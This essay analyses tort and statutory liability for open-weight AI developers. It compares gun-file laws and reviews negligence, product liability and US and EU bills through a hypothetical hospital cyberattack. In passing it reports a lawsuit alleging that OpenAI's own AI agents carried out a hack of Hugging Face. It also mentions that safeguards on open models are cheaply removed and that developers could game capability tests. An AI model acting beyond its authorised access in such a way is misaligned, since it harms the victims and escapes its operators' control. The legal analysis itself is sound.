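A legislature could not adapt New Jersey's law to AI models just by replacing "firearm" with "cyberattack". The law's phrase "may be used to" is narrow enough for gun files, which have one main function. Because a general language model has many functions, a ban on distributing weights that "may be used to" commit a serious crime would cover nearly every such model, including weak ones that add little to what a search engine provides.

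Krause's reasons for finding New Jersey's law clear would not apply to such a ban. She relied on the law's exclusion of most code, but the ban would cover nearly all models. She could also disregard a gun file's other uses, whereas people download a general model mainly for its other uses.

Legislators could instead consider the publisher's purpose. California does this with gun-making machines, which it defines partly by how companies design and market them. A similar definition would cover a model fine-tuned for hacking and advertised to criminals, but not a general-purpose model equally capable of hacking, because its developer could truthfully say that it was built for ordinary work.

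A threshold based on tested capability would deal with that problem. For example, the law might cover any model that can break into a certain kind of network without human help. It would have to specify the tasks, the tools and computing power the model may use, and how often it must succeed. Testers should also try the model without its refusals and after some fine-tuning, since downloaders can do both cheaply. Otherwise a developer could pass the test by relying on safeguards that downloaders would remove.

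Such a rule could be clear enough to satisfy Krause if the tests were public and a developer could run them before release. But setting the threshold would be difficult. In Epoch AI's hacking scores, the open model GLM-5.3 is only three points above a closed model from March, so with a threshold between them, the law would treat them differently even though they may be equally dangerous. A fixed threshold would also become outdated as ordinary models improved, and it would do little good once people could download a foreign model above it. Regulators would need to revise it often, perhaps by comparing each new model with the open models already available.

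A law that punished only knowing distribution would also give AI developers a reason not to test their models. Someone who posts a gun file usually knows what it is for, but a developer may not know that its model can attack a power grid unless it has tested for that. The law would therefore need to require testing before release and judge the developer by what a proper test would have found at the time.

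The gun statutes also allow distribution to licensed manufacturers, whom a publisher can identify by their licences. No equivalent licence exists for people who use AI models. A law restricting model weights would have to specify which universities, hospitals and security companies could still receive them, who would check their eligibility, and whether they could share altered versions with each other.

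### The role of hosting sites

Hosting sites are an obvious place to enforce a law on weights, since many people find models there and large files are inconvenient to pass around. In the California case, the state did not sue Odysee, which stores the Gatalog's files. The presumption in section 3273.61 applies to a site's operators only if the site encourages making guns or sharing gun files. A similar rule for weights would probably exempt a general hosting site that takes down restricted models when it learns of them, but cover a site set up to collect models for hacking.

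Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act may keep states from going much further, because it generally prevents them from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Defense Distributed raised the Act in the trial court but not on appeal, so Krause did not consider how it limits a law like New Jersey's. The Act would not protect a developer that posts its own weights.

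A hosting site would also need to know which files to remove. It can easily recognise an exact copy of a restricted model, but fine-tuning changes the weights, so an altered copy may not match. Testing every upload for dangerous abilities would be expensive for a site with many models. A more workable rule would have a regulator publish a list of restricted models and require sites to remove those models and any versions they know are derived from them. People who upload altered models often say which model they started from, but someone trying to avoid the rule could leave that out.

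## What ordinary tort law would ask of an open-weight developer

Most early tort suits over general-purpose AI models concern what a chatbot told its user, so there is little case law on crimes that strangers commit with published weights. A larger version of the invented hospital case shows how the ordinary rules might apply if no statute protected the developer. Suppose a company trains a powerful model and publishes its weights for free. Someone the police never identify disables the safeguards, and an attack using the altered model shuts down the computer systems of dozens of hospitals. Patients die, and the damage comes to $2 billion. The hospitals and the patients' families sue the company.

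Plaintiffs' main claim would be negligence. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

### Whether the developer owed a duty

Some of the New York court's reasons for finding no duty in *Hamilton* depended on the chain of distributors, shops and thieves between a gun maker and a gunman. Open release has no such chain, because one company trains the whole model, decides to publish it and gives the files to anyone who asks. Before release, that company is in a better position than anyone else to prevent misuse. Courts impose duties on landlords and employers partly for that reason.

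The *Hamilton* judges also feared creating a duty to almost everyone. That concern applies equally to AI, because any organisation with a computer network could be the victim of an attack using the model. California's highest court had a similar worry when it held in *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023) that employers had no duty to stop workers from carrying Covid home to their families. Ramakrishnan cites that case for the principle that judges may refuse to recognise a duty if its consequences for the community would be intolerable.

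Much would depend on how the judge described the developer's conduct. If the complaint is that the developer failed to control a criminal, the traditional answer is that it had no duty to do so. But the hospitals could argue that the developer created the danger by publishing the model. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, summarises state tort law in its Restatements. Under their general rule, people whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily have to take reasonable care.

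Ramakrishnan thinks this rule extends to conduct that enables someone else's crime. In 2008, for example, Florida's highest court held that a laboratory that kept anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and killing people with it. The case helps the hospitals because it shows that a very severe and foreseeable danger can justify a duty to strangers. But the comparison with a general-purpose model is limited, because most people who download one use it lawfully, while few people have a lawful use for anthrax.

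The developer could rely on the Institute's commentary about shops. It treats selling cars and guns as socially acceptable business, and advises judges to review claims of poor customer screening before letting juries hear them. Courts have held, for instance, that car dealers need not check whether a buyer has a driving licence. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has argued that liability should attach to specific applications of a technology, not to the underlying model.

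Ramakrishnan considers it indefensible to free developers from all liability for enabling misuse, but also rejects holding them liable for every crime a model makes easier. In one of the article's examples, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from someone's crypto wallet. Holding the developer liable just for releasing a model that teaches well would be implausible.

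A court could limit the developer's duty to abilities that the developer knew, or should have known, could cause severe physical harm. The developer would have to take care in deciding what to publish, but it would not have to vet its users, which is impossible once the weights are public. Courts seem more likely to accept this than a general duty to prevent misuse, though courts in different states could easily disagree.

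Even then, the court might exclude much of the $2 billion. Negligence law protects mainly against physical injury and property damage, and allows claims for purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. The families of patients who died would have the strongest claims. A hospital that lost income from cancelled operations would have a weaker one, and its claim for the cost of restoring its records might depend on whether the court regarded lost data as property damage.

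### What the developer could have done before release

If the developer owed a duty, the jury would decide whether it took reasonable care. Under a well-known test that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden would have been less than the harm the precaution could be expected to prevent. The burden includes any benefits that people would lose because of the precaution.

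The jury would focus on what the developer did before publication, because it could not correct or withdraw the copies afterwards. The developer could have tested what the model could do without its safeguards, and given hospitals and software companies early access so they could find and fix weaknesses before the weights came out. Ramakrishnan notes that Anthropic released one of its closed models first to a limited group that included custodians of critical infrastructure.

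The company could also have given the weights only to approved researchers and let everyone else use the model through its servers. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) say that treating AI as either "open" or "closed" is a dangerous oversimplification. The hospitals could use the same point against a developer that defended its release by listing the general benefits of openness, since a more limited release might have kept many of those benefits.

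The developer could also have left dangerous material out of the training data. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the data for its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). In Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, and a version trained on the unfiltered data solved 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

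The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the hacking ability that the new training would otherwise have added, so the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. The precaution therefore reduced the added danger only modestly.

The hospitals could still use Moonshot's example to show that such filtering is practical. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test, so the filtering evidently did not ruin it for ordinary work. A developer that skipped this precaution would have to explain why. It might answer that one competitor's choice does not set the industry standard, or that it used a better precaution instead.

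It might also say that defenders need hacking skills to find and fix flaws. Ramakrishnan expects this argument to strengthen as capable models spread, because one more open model would then give attackers little extra help but could still help defenders. The article acknowledges that nobody yet knows which side AI will help more. The answer could also differ between victims, since a large software company can quickly repair a flaw a model finds, while a small hospital may run old equipment it can't easily update.

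The hospitals might argue instead that no precaution would have been enough and that the company should not have published the model. The law professor Gabriel Weil doubts that negligence law can handle such claims, because courts usually look at how carefully someone carried out an activity rather than the choice to engage in it. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. *Lance* supports the principle but would rarely decide a case about a general-purpose model, which is safe and useful for most people who download it.

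In court, good tests would be evidence that the developer took care, but if they showed that the model could attack hospitals, they would also be evidence that the developer knew of the danger. If it released the model anyway, the jury might add punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. Ramakrishnan warns that this gives companies a reason not to test. A court could reduce the problem by treating a failure to test as carelessness in itself.

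### Whether the release caused the damage

The hospitals would have to prove which model the attacker used. The publisher of an open model has no logs of its use, so investigators might have to find the files on the attacker's computer. Ramakrishnan points out that this difficulty gives developers an incentive to choose the riskier form of release. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a jury may find a developer careless for taking that risk without a good reason.

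Even if investigators identify the model, the developer would say that the attacker could have used another one. On Moonshot's hacking test, a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%, higher than the released version of Kimi. If someone attacked hospitals with Kimi, Moonshot could argue that keeping its weights private would have changed nothing. Without the cuts, Kimi would have beaten DeepSeek's model, so the precaution helps Moonshot's case on causation as well as on carelessness.

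The law does not always excuse a defendant because someone else would have caused the same harm. A man who shoots someone is liable even if a second gunman was waiting around the corner. A developer has a stronger claim to this defence than the gunman, because it attacked nobody and the hospitals' case rests on the difference its release made. The Illinois judges who dismissed Chicago's suit also gave weight to the likelihood that other shops would replace the sales. The defence should work best for a developer whose model is no more capable than existing open ones, and worst for the first developer to release a model with a new ability.

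The hospitals must also show that the developer's specific failure caused the damage. If they complain that it failed to filter its training data, they have to show that filtering would have prevented the attack. Moonshot's filtered model solved about nine-tenths as many tasks as the unfiltered one. The developer would cite such figures to argue that the attack would have succeeded even with filtering, although test scores don't measure the chance that a real attack succeeds. The hospitals would have a stronger case if the developer had failed to give defenders early access and the attacker used a flaw that early access would have given the hospitals time to fix.

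Weil thinks this requirement will defeat many claims against AI developers, because nobody can trace a harmful output through the workings of a model. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules of proof when a defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a government hospital prescribed her twice the maximum dose of a drug. Nobody could prove that the extra dose, rather than the drug itself, caused the disease. The federal appeals court for New York ruled for her family, reasoning that the overdose was wrongful precisely because it made such side effects more likely.

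A judge might apply the same reasoning to a model known to have serious hacking ability. That would be a bigger step than the one the court took in *Zuchowicz*, where the patient had certainly taken the drug and no criminal was involved.

The stranger's crimes do not necessarily break the causal chain between the release and the damage. Under the Restatement, a crime does not prevent liability if its likelihood is what makes the defendant's conduct careless. Ordinary tort law also has no clause like the one in PLCAA that would make the attacker's act the sole proximate cause.

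The developer could hardly claim that such an attack was unforeseeable. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that open models' growing hacking skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot announced its cuts to Kimi's hacking ability as fears grew that AI could greatly increase hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Such a precaution shows that a company foresaw the danger, but it is also the company's best evidence that it tried to reduce it.

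It is also foreseeable that someone will remove the safeguards, because doing so is cheap and people have done it to earlier models. That distinguishes the hospital case from one of Ramakrishnan's examples, in which a university carelessly adapts a model for diagnosing rare diseases and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. In that example, the original developer should not be liable unless it had reason to doubt the university's competence. Williams and colleagues add that developers probably cannot predict the risks of every possible modification. A court could accept that and still hold a developer responsible for failing to anticipate the most obvious modification, which is removing the safeguards.

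Some states would let the jury assign part of the blame to the unidentified attacker. If the jury assigned the attacker 80%, the developer's share of the $2 billion would still be $400 million.

A pending suit against OpenAI is unlikely to settle these questions. A public interest law group sued the company in September 2026 over a breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, arguing that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's own AI agents carried out the attack, so no stranger's crime came between the company and the harm. Liability is uncertain even in this simpler situation, and Anthropic has warned that responsibility for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

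### Whether the developer aided the attacker

The hospitals might also claim that the developer aided and abetted the attack. They would probably lose under the test the Supreme Court used in the Mexico and *Twitter* cases. The developer offered the same files to everyone, gave the attacker no special help and did not know of the plan. It also had less contact with the attacker than a social-media company has with its users, because its involvement ended with the download.

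The claim would be stronger against a developer that had trained a model specifically for break-ins and advertised it to criminals, or had helped a particular user after learning what the user intended. It could also be stronger against the person who disabled the safeguards, if that person did so to help the attacker, but the hospitals don't know who that was.

If the hospitals lost this claim, they could still sue for negligence, which Mexico could not do. They would not have to prove that the developer wanted anyone to commit a crime.

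### Whether a free download is a product

Product liability could help the hospitals if they could not prove carelessness, but they would first have to show that the weights are a product. American courts have not settled whether software is one. In 2023, a California judge decided that social-media platforms were not products, but let negligence claims against them go ahead. A Missouri appeals court decided in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida treated AI chatbots as products, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. All of these rulings were about services that companies ran for their users, not files that people downloaded.

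Product liability also generally applies only to businesses that sell or distribute products commercially. A free download can qualify, because the Restatement includes companies that give products away to promote other commercial activity. Moonshot, for example, sells access to Kimi and also publishes the weights, which might attract customers to the paid service, so a court could regard the free release as part of its business. A university that published a model only for research would almost certainly fall outside product liability, though it could still be liable for negligence.

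If the weights were a product, the hospitals would have to identify a defect. A model that follows its user's instructions is working as intended, much as the revolver in *Kelley* was. In many states, though, a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. A model trained on filtered data might be such an alternative. The developer would answer that someone altered its product after release, which is often a defence, but a weaker one if the alteration was foreseeable.

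Product liability normally covers everyone in the chain of distribution, so applying it to free releases could also affect people with much less control over the model. Ramakrishnan imagines a hobbyist who downloads a defective model and offers it to the public as part of an app. If a free release without any commercial motive counted as distribution, the hobbyist could be liable for defects in a model that someone else had trained. Courts could exempt the hobbyist, but would then have to decide who else deserved an exemption.

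Some lawyers would go further and make developers pay for harm even if they were careful and the model had no defect. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues for applying strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to advanced AI, because nobody can fully remove the risk it poses to digital infrastructure. Courts would probably resist this for open weights, because they have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things rather than to those who supply them, and have refused to apply it to gun sales. The doctrine also excludes common activities, so it would become harder to apply as more companies released capable models.

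Congress could impose such liability by statute. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models.

The European Union has settled some of these points by legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Injured people must prove a defect but not carelessness. A company cannot reduce its liability to them on the ground that a third party's act also contributed to the damage. In a European version of the hospital case, the patients' families could use the directive but the hospitals could not, since only individuals can claim under it.

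The directive does not cover free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a model as a hobby would probably be exempt. Charging nothing does not guarantee an exemption, because a company can supply a product commercially without asking for payment. It is less clear how the exclusion applies to a company that gives away weights and sells a related service, or whether weights count as open-source software if the developer keeps the training data and code private. A manufacturer that builds exempt software into a commercial product is responsible for defects in that software.

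### Whether openness earns an exemption

*Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi 2026) argues that tort law gives developers no special exemption for giving their models away. Choi compares such an exemption to charitable immunity, a doctrine that protected charities from suits by people they injured. Most American states have abandoned or greatly limited that doctrine. In Choi's view, people who give something away still have to take reasonable care, even if the gift is generous and useful to the public.

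Choi had already made a similar argument about ordinary software in *Tainted Source Code* (2025), which compares donated code with donated food and blood. Judges did not excuse donors of bad food just because they were generous. Legislatures later created limited safe harbors. A 1996 federal law, for instance, generally protects people who donate food in good faith, but not if they are grossly negligent.

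This is a good answer to a developer that claims an exemption, but it does not prove that the developer owed the hospitals a duty. Someone who donates spoiled food directly harms the person who eats it. Here, a criminal altered the model and used it to harm people who had never used it themselves. A charity that gave away kitchen knives would not usually have to pay for a stabbing, even without charitable immunity.

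Developers often publish software under a licence that disclaims responsibility for damage. The disclaimer may limit claims by people who accept the licence when they download the model, but the hospitals never agreed to it.

People who fear for open-source developers worry more about how lawsuits would affect useful work. In comments to the US government, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) warned that broad regulation of open models based on speculative risks could undermine democratic values. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work*, a newsletter essay sceptical of extending product liability to software, suggests that some trial lawyers support the idea because it would bring them more business. Even if that is true, it doesn't show whether the extension would be good policy.

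The concern that strict liability would discourage useful work is more serious. A developer earns little or nothing from most of the good that other people do with its free model, but it would have to pay for all the harm. Ramakrishnan therefore prefers negligence, under which a jury can consider benefits such as outside safety research and more competition for the large companies.

Even a careful developer might have to pay lawyers for years, as the gun makers did, and a university laboratory could decide that publishing was not worth the risk. Ramakrishnan suggests that judges can limit this by dismissing weak claims early. That would help, but small developers would not know which claims judges considered weak until courts had decided several such cases.

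### Why liability may not pay for precautions

Even if the hospitals had a good claim, the threat of a lawsuit might not make the developer careful enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the release carries a 1% risk of the $2 billion attack, for an expected cost to society of $20 million. A $5 million precaution that halved the risk would cut that expected cost by $10 million, so leaving it out would be careless under Hand's test.

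If the developer is worth $300 million, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $3 million. If only one claim in five would succeed, that maximum falls to $0.6 million. Halving the risk then saves the developer at most $0.3 million, far less than the $5 million it would have to spend.

| Who bears the loss (invented figures) | Expected loss | Saving from the $5 million precaution |
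|---|---|---|
| Society | $20 million | $10 million |
| Developer worth $300 million, every claim succeeds | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| Developer worth $300 million, one claim in five succeeds | $0.6 million | $0.3 million |
| Developer worth over $2 billion, one claim in five succeeds | $4 million | $2 million |

The developer's limited wealth is only part of the problem. A company that could afford the full $2 billion would still save just $2 million if four in five claims failed. Making claims easier to win would not be enough either, because the smaller company would save only $1.5 million even if every claim succeeded. Its victims would recover only 15% of their losses if they took everything it had.

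A low success rate is plausible because of the problems with proof, and this precaution adds another. It would have prevented only half of such attacks, so the hospitals could not show that it would more likely than not have prevented this one. Unless the court relaxed the usual standard, as in *Zuchowicz*, the hospitals might lose on causation even though the developer had been careless.

The table leaves out an advantage of negligence over strict liability. The precaution makes an attack less likely under either rule, but under negligence it can also protect the developer in court if an attack happens anyway. Suppose that under negligence a careless developer would always lose and a careful one would always win. A company worth $500 million would then break even on the $5 million precaution, because it would avoid a 1% risk of losing everything. Under strict liability, the precaution would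 only cut that risk to 0.5%, so a company would have to be worth $1 billion to break even.

Ramakrishnan makes the same point with larger sums. If a company worth less than $1 trillion can choose between a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage and a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion, strict liability gives it no reason to prefer the first, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Under a negligence rule, it might survive by showing that it had chosen the safer option.

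Bad publicity from a lawsuit could add to the pressure on developers, since some studies have found that companies fear damage to their reputation more than the money they might have to pay. But an open-weight developer may be a small company or a group of volunteers with little reputation to lose. The strongest open models come from Chinese companies, and American victims might also struggle to collect a judgment from a company with few assets in the United States.

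Requiring developers to carry insurance could make more money available to victims, and insurers might charge less to companies that took precautions. But Ramakrishnan notes that general-purpose models are hard to insure because people can misuse them in many ways. The article concludes that liability is not enough, and calls for government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers investigate and reduce the risks in advance. A regulator could require the $5 million precaution whether the developer was worth $300 million or $300 billion.

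## Proposed immunity for AI developers compared with the gun statute

Ordinary tort law leaves open-weight developers' liability uncertain. Some legislators have proposed shielding AI developers from suits over misuse or errors, while others have proposed making developers easier to sue. As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted neither kind of bill.

### The main proposals for immunity

The White House framework of 20 March 2026 asks Congress to stop states from penalising developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". Cooper and colleagues likened this proposal to both gun makers' immunity and Section 230, the federal shield for websites. They stress that the framework is a wish list, not statutory text. The framework would bar states from regulating AI development but let them keep enforcing generally applicable laws, such as fraud and consumer protection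 laws.

It is unclear whether a negligence suit would survive. Negligence law applies to everyone, so it could count as a generally applicable law. But awarding damages could count as penalising the developer for the attacker's crime. Even without the sentence about third parties, the ban on regulating development might bar such suits. A 2025 critique of an earlier preemption text, on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, argued that the Supreme Court reads "regulating" to include common-law and product liability claims. Congress could avoid the dispute by stating whether suits for damages survive.

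Illinois legislators considered SB 3444, a bill to limit the liability of frontier AI developers. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that developers would not be liable for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would extend to harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that a model helped someone make. A developer would need a public safety plan, though the bill has no measure to enforce this. A developer that caused the harm intentionally or recklessly would lose the protection.

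OpenAI backed SB 3444. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require safety and child-protection plans and make developers liable for certain injuries to children. Experts told Munis in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. The frontier AI law Illinois enacted in 2026 was SB 315, which requires large developers to undergo independent audits, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains.

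The RISE Act, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill (*S. 2081*), addresses a different problem, which is liability for errors that AI products make when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses them to serve a client. It would protect developers from this liability if they published a model card, which describes the training data, tests and known limits, and a model specification, roughly the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. A developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would have to update both documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. A developer that missed the deadline would lose its immunity for later harm that the delay caused.

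PLCAA bars most suits against gun makers over crimes committed with their guns, but allows some over defects. The RISE Act would do nearly the reverse for AI developers, barring suits over an AI product's own errors but not suits over its criminal misuse. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the bill in June 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee. Congress had not enacted it by 1 December 2025, the effective date given in its text.

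In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposed giving AI developers immunity in exchange for oversight. The government would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers that chose to join. Certified developers would be immune from tort suits over other people's misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful. The government could withdraw the licence of a private body that neglected its job. Virginia's legislature considered licensing such bodies in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but only ordered a study.

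| | PLCAA | White House framework | Illinois SB 3444 | RISE Act | Ball's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Licensed gun makers and dealers, ammunition sellers, trade associations | AI developers | Frontier AI developers | AI developers | Developers with a certificate from a licensed private body |
| Claims barred | Most suits over criminal or unlawful misuse | State penalties for a third party's unlawful conduct | Suits over 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Suits over errors in professional use | Tort suits over other people's misuse |
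| Conditions | Federal licence, except for ammunition sellers | None stated | Public safety plan | Published documents, kept up to date | Meeting the body's standards and passing its audits |
| Exceptions | Six, including knowingly breaking a gun-sales law | None stated | Intent or recklessness | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud, knowing misrepresentation | Recklessness, gross negligence, deceit |
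| State law | Displaced for the barred suits | Partly displaced, but general laws remain | Changes Illinois law only | Displaced for the barred suits | Depends on which legislature adopts it |
| Open weights | Not covered | No separate rule | Covered if the publisher is a frontier developer | Publisher can qualify | Publisher can qualify if the standards allow open release |

### What developers would do in return

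The gun trade already had licences, serial numbers and background checks when Congress gave it immunity through PLCAA. The White House framework sets no conditions for AI developers' immunity. Immunity is conditional on a plan under SB 3444 and on documents under the RISE Act. Of these proposals, only the RISE Act limits immunity by the kind of user, so a patient who asked the product the same question as a doctor and got the same wrong answer could still sue. The developer would not have to check who its users are, though.

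Ball's plan comes closest to a licensing system, because an outside body would inspect a developer before it got any protection. It goes further than gun law in one respect, since a federal gun licence does not require an expert to judge the maker's designs safe. But none of the four proposals would create a record of who holds a copy of a model, like the records dealers keep of gun sales.

Whether an open-weight publisher could meet such conditions depends on when they apply. PLCAA does not require a gun maker to control its guns after selling them, and tracing a gun usually identifies only its first buyer. Comparable rules for weights would cover testing before release, published warnings and perhaps a check on each person who downloads the files from the developer. A publisher could do all of these. It could also satisfy the RISE Act's duty to update, which covers documents, not copies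 of the model. But the publisher sees little of how people use its model, so it would discover fewer failures and have fewer updates to make.

No publisher of open weights could meet a requirement to monitor users, close accounts or repair every copy. If Ball's private bodies adopted standards like these, only closed models could earn the certificate. The plan would also need a rule for developers that lose their certificates. A closed developer could switch its model off that day, but other people would keep running an open model for years. If protection depended on having a certificate at the time of release, the publisher would know whether it was protected, but it would have less reason to warn people about dangers it discovered later. If protection depended on having one at the time of the harm, the publisher could become liable for copies it could not recall.

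### Federal bills since the White House framework

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that it would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It exempted generally applicable laws, which would normally include negligence law, and laws governing models after deployment, including their distribution. A state law on publishing weights might therefore have remained enforceable, though a court could have treated the decision to publish as part of development.

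On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Like Ball's plan, it relies on private auditors licensed by the government. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. But the bill gives immunity to the auditor, not the developer. If a model caused a catastrophe after a licensed auditor had assessed it, victims could sue the auditor only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct.

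The bill would give the developer no immunity, even if the auditor had found its safeguards adequate. The families in the hospital case could still sue it for negligence, because the bill preserves generally applicable state laws that do not target AI developers. It displaces only state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The displaced audit rules include any requirement, meant to reduce catastrophic risk, that a developer get approval before release, so a state could not set up that kind of licensing scheme for open weights.

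The bill lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", so a developer that released the weights of a closed frontier model would probably have to publish a new report on its catastrophic risks by the time of the release. Large developers would also have to file their names, addresses and main owners with the Commerce Department each year before they could develop or deploy a frontier model. This requirement resembles the register of licensed gun makers, but involves no test of fitness.

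The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension order would cover fine-tuned versions and would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted together with them. Someone who had already downloaded the weights and ran them independently would probably not be bound, so the power would be useful against an open model mainly in the days before its release.

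LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

Meanwhile, senators were discussing whether to require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, wrote that the bill would involve federal courts in disputes over the government's decisions. Stan adds that the government could block a release it judged unsafe, that this decision could be challenged in court, and that the negotiators had published no text. The talks between Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had stalled by the end of September. Cruz said any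 committee vote would have to wait for the session after the November election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

### Proposals to make developers easier to sue

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 29 September, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. The bill would create a federal right to sue AI developers for careless design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about a product. Developers would also be strictly liable for a defect that made a product unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". PLCAA, by contrast, usually rules out a defect claim if the shooter committed a crime by pulling the trigger.

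The bill has no exemption for open models or free releases. It treats anyone who designs, produces or substantially modifies an AI system as a developer, even for personal use, so a volunteer who adapted a model could count as one. Developers could not use their terms and conditions to unreasonably limit liability, so the disclaimers in ordinary open-source licences might not be enforceable. The bill would also apply to suits over harm that happened before it became law. PLCAA applied to past events too, but it ended suits that victims had already filed.

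The proposed rules for foreign developers may matter even more for open weights. A foreign developer would need to appoint an agent in the United States before offering a model there. If a court could not reach the developer, or if the developer was insolvent, victims could sue whoever deployed the model "to the same extent". An American company running a Chinese open model could then have to pay for defects it did not create and could not easily find. That risk would make closed American models look safer than Chinese open ones to a company choosing between the two.

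In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, offered states a model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. The bill would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. If several developers contributed to a model, each would be a manufacturer, expressly including any that released weights that made the harmful use possible.

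A developer could escape liability by proving that someone else altered the model in an unforeseeable way and that the alteration caused the harm. But the bill excludes from this defence any alteration that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". Since people routinely strip the safeguards from open models, a developer who releases one could hardly ever use their removal as a defence.

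To decide whether a model was defective, a court would weigh how well the developer had tested it, including with its safeguards removed. It would also weigh access controls, monitoring of use, and the ability to update or withdraw the model. Open release would not automatically make a model defective, but an open-weight publisher would start at a disadvantage. Developers would also have to keep logs of the model's behaviour for six years. If a publisher had none because the model ran on other people's computers, a court could assume that the missing logs would have hurt its case.

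The model bill covers any harm that occurs after it takes effect, even if the developer released the AI model earlier. A closed developer would have 90 days to improve its safeguards or retire an old model. An open developer could do neither for copies already in circulation, so it would become liable under the new rules for a release it could no longer undo. A legislature could fix this by applying the bill only to models released after it takes effect.

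Other proposals leave more gaps. Senator Marsha Blackburn's proposed TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would require developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm "to users", with enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission, according to the National Law Review. The patients in the hospital case were not users of the model. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* notes that a general savings clause limits how much state law the bill displaces. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat also proposed a draft in October 2026 to help people harmed by AI sue developers.

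### The hospital case under SB 3444 and the AI LEAD Act

In the hospital case, an unidentified attacker removed an open model's safeguards and did $2 billion of damage. Suppose SB 3444 were law, the attack was of a kind it covered, and the developer had published a safety plan. The developer could then gain immunity because the damage was greater. If 60 patients had died or suffered serious injuries, the developer would have no immunity with $900 million in property damage, but it would have immunity with $1.1 billion.

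Both sides would also have reasons to classify the hospitals' lost records as either property or financial loss. The hospitals would want them to count as property under ordinary tort law, but under SB 3444 that could push the total over $1 billion and end the suit. The developer would need to call them property to win immunity, but would rather call them financial loss if the immunity failed.

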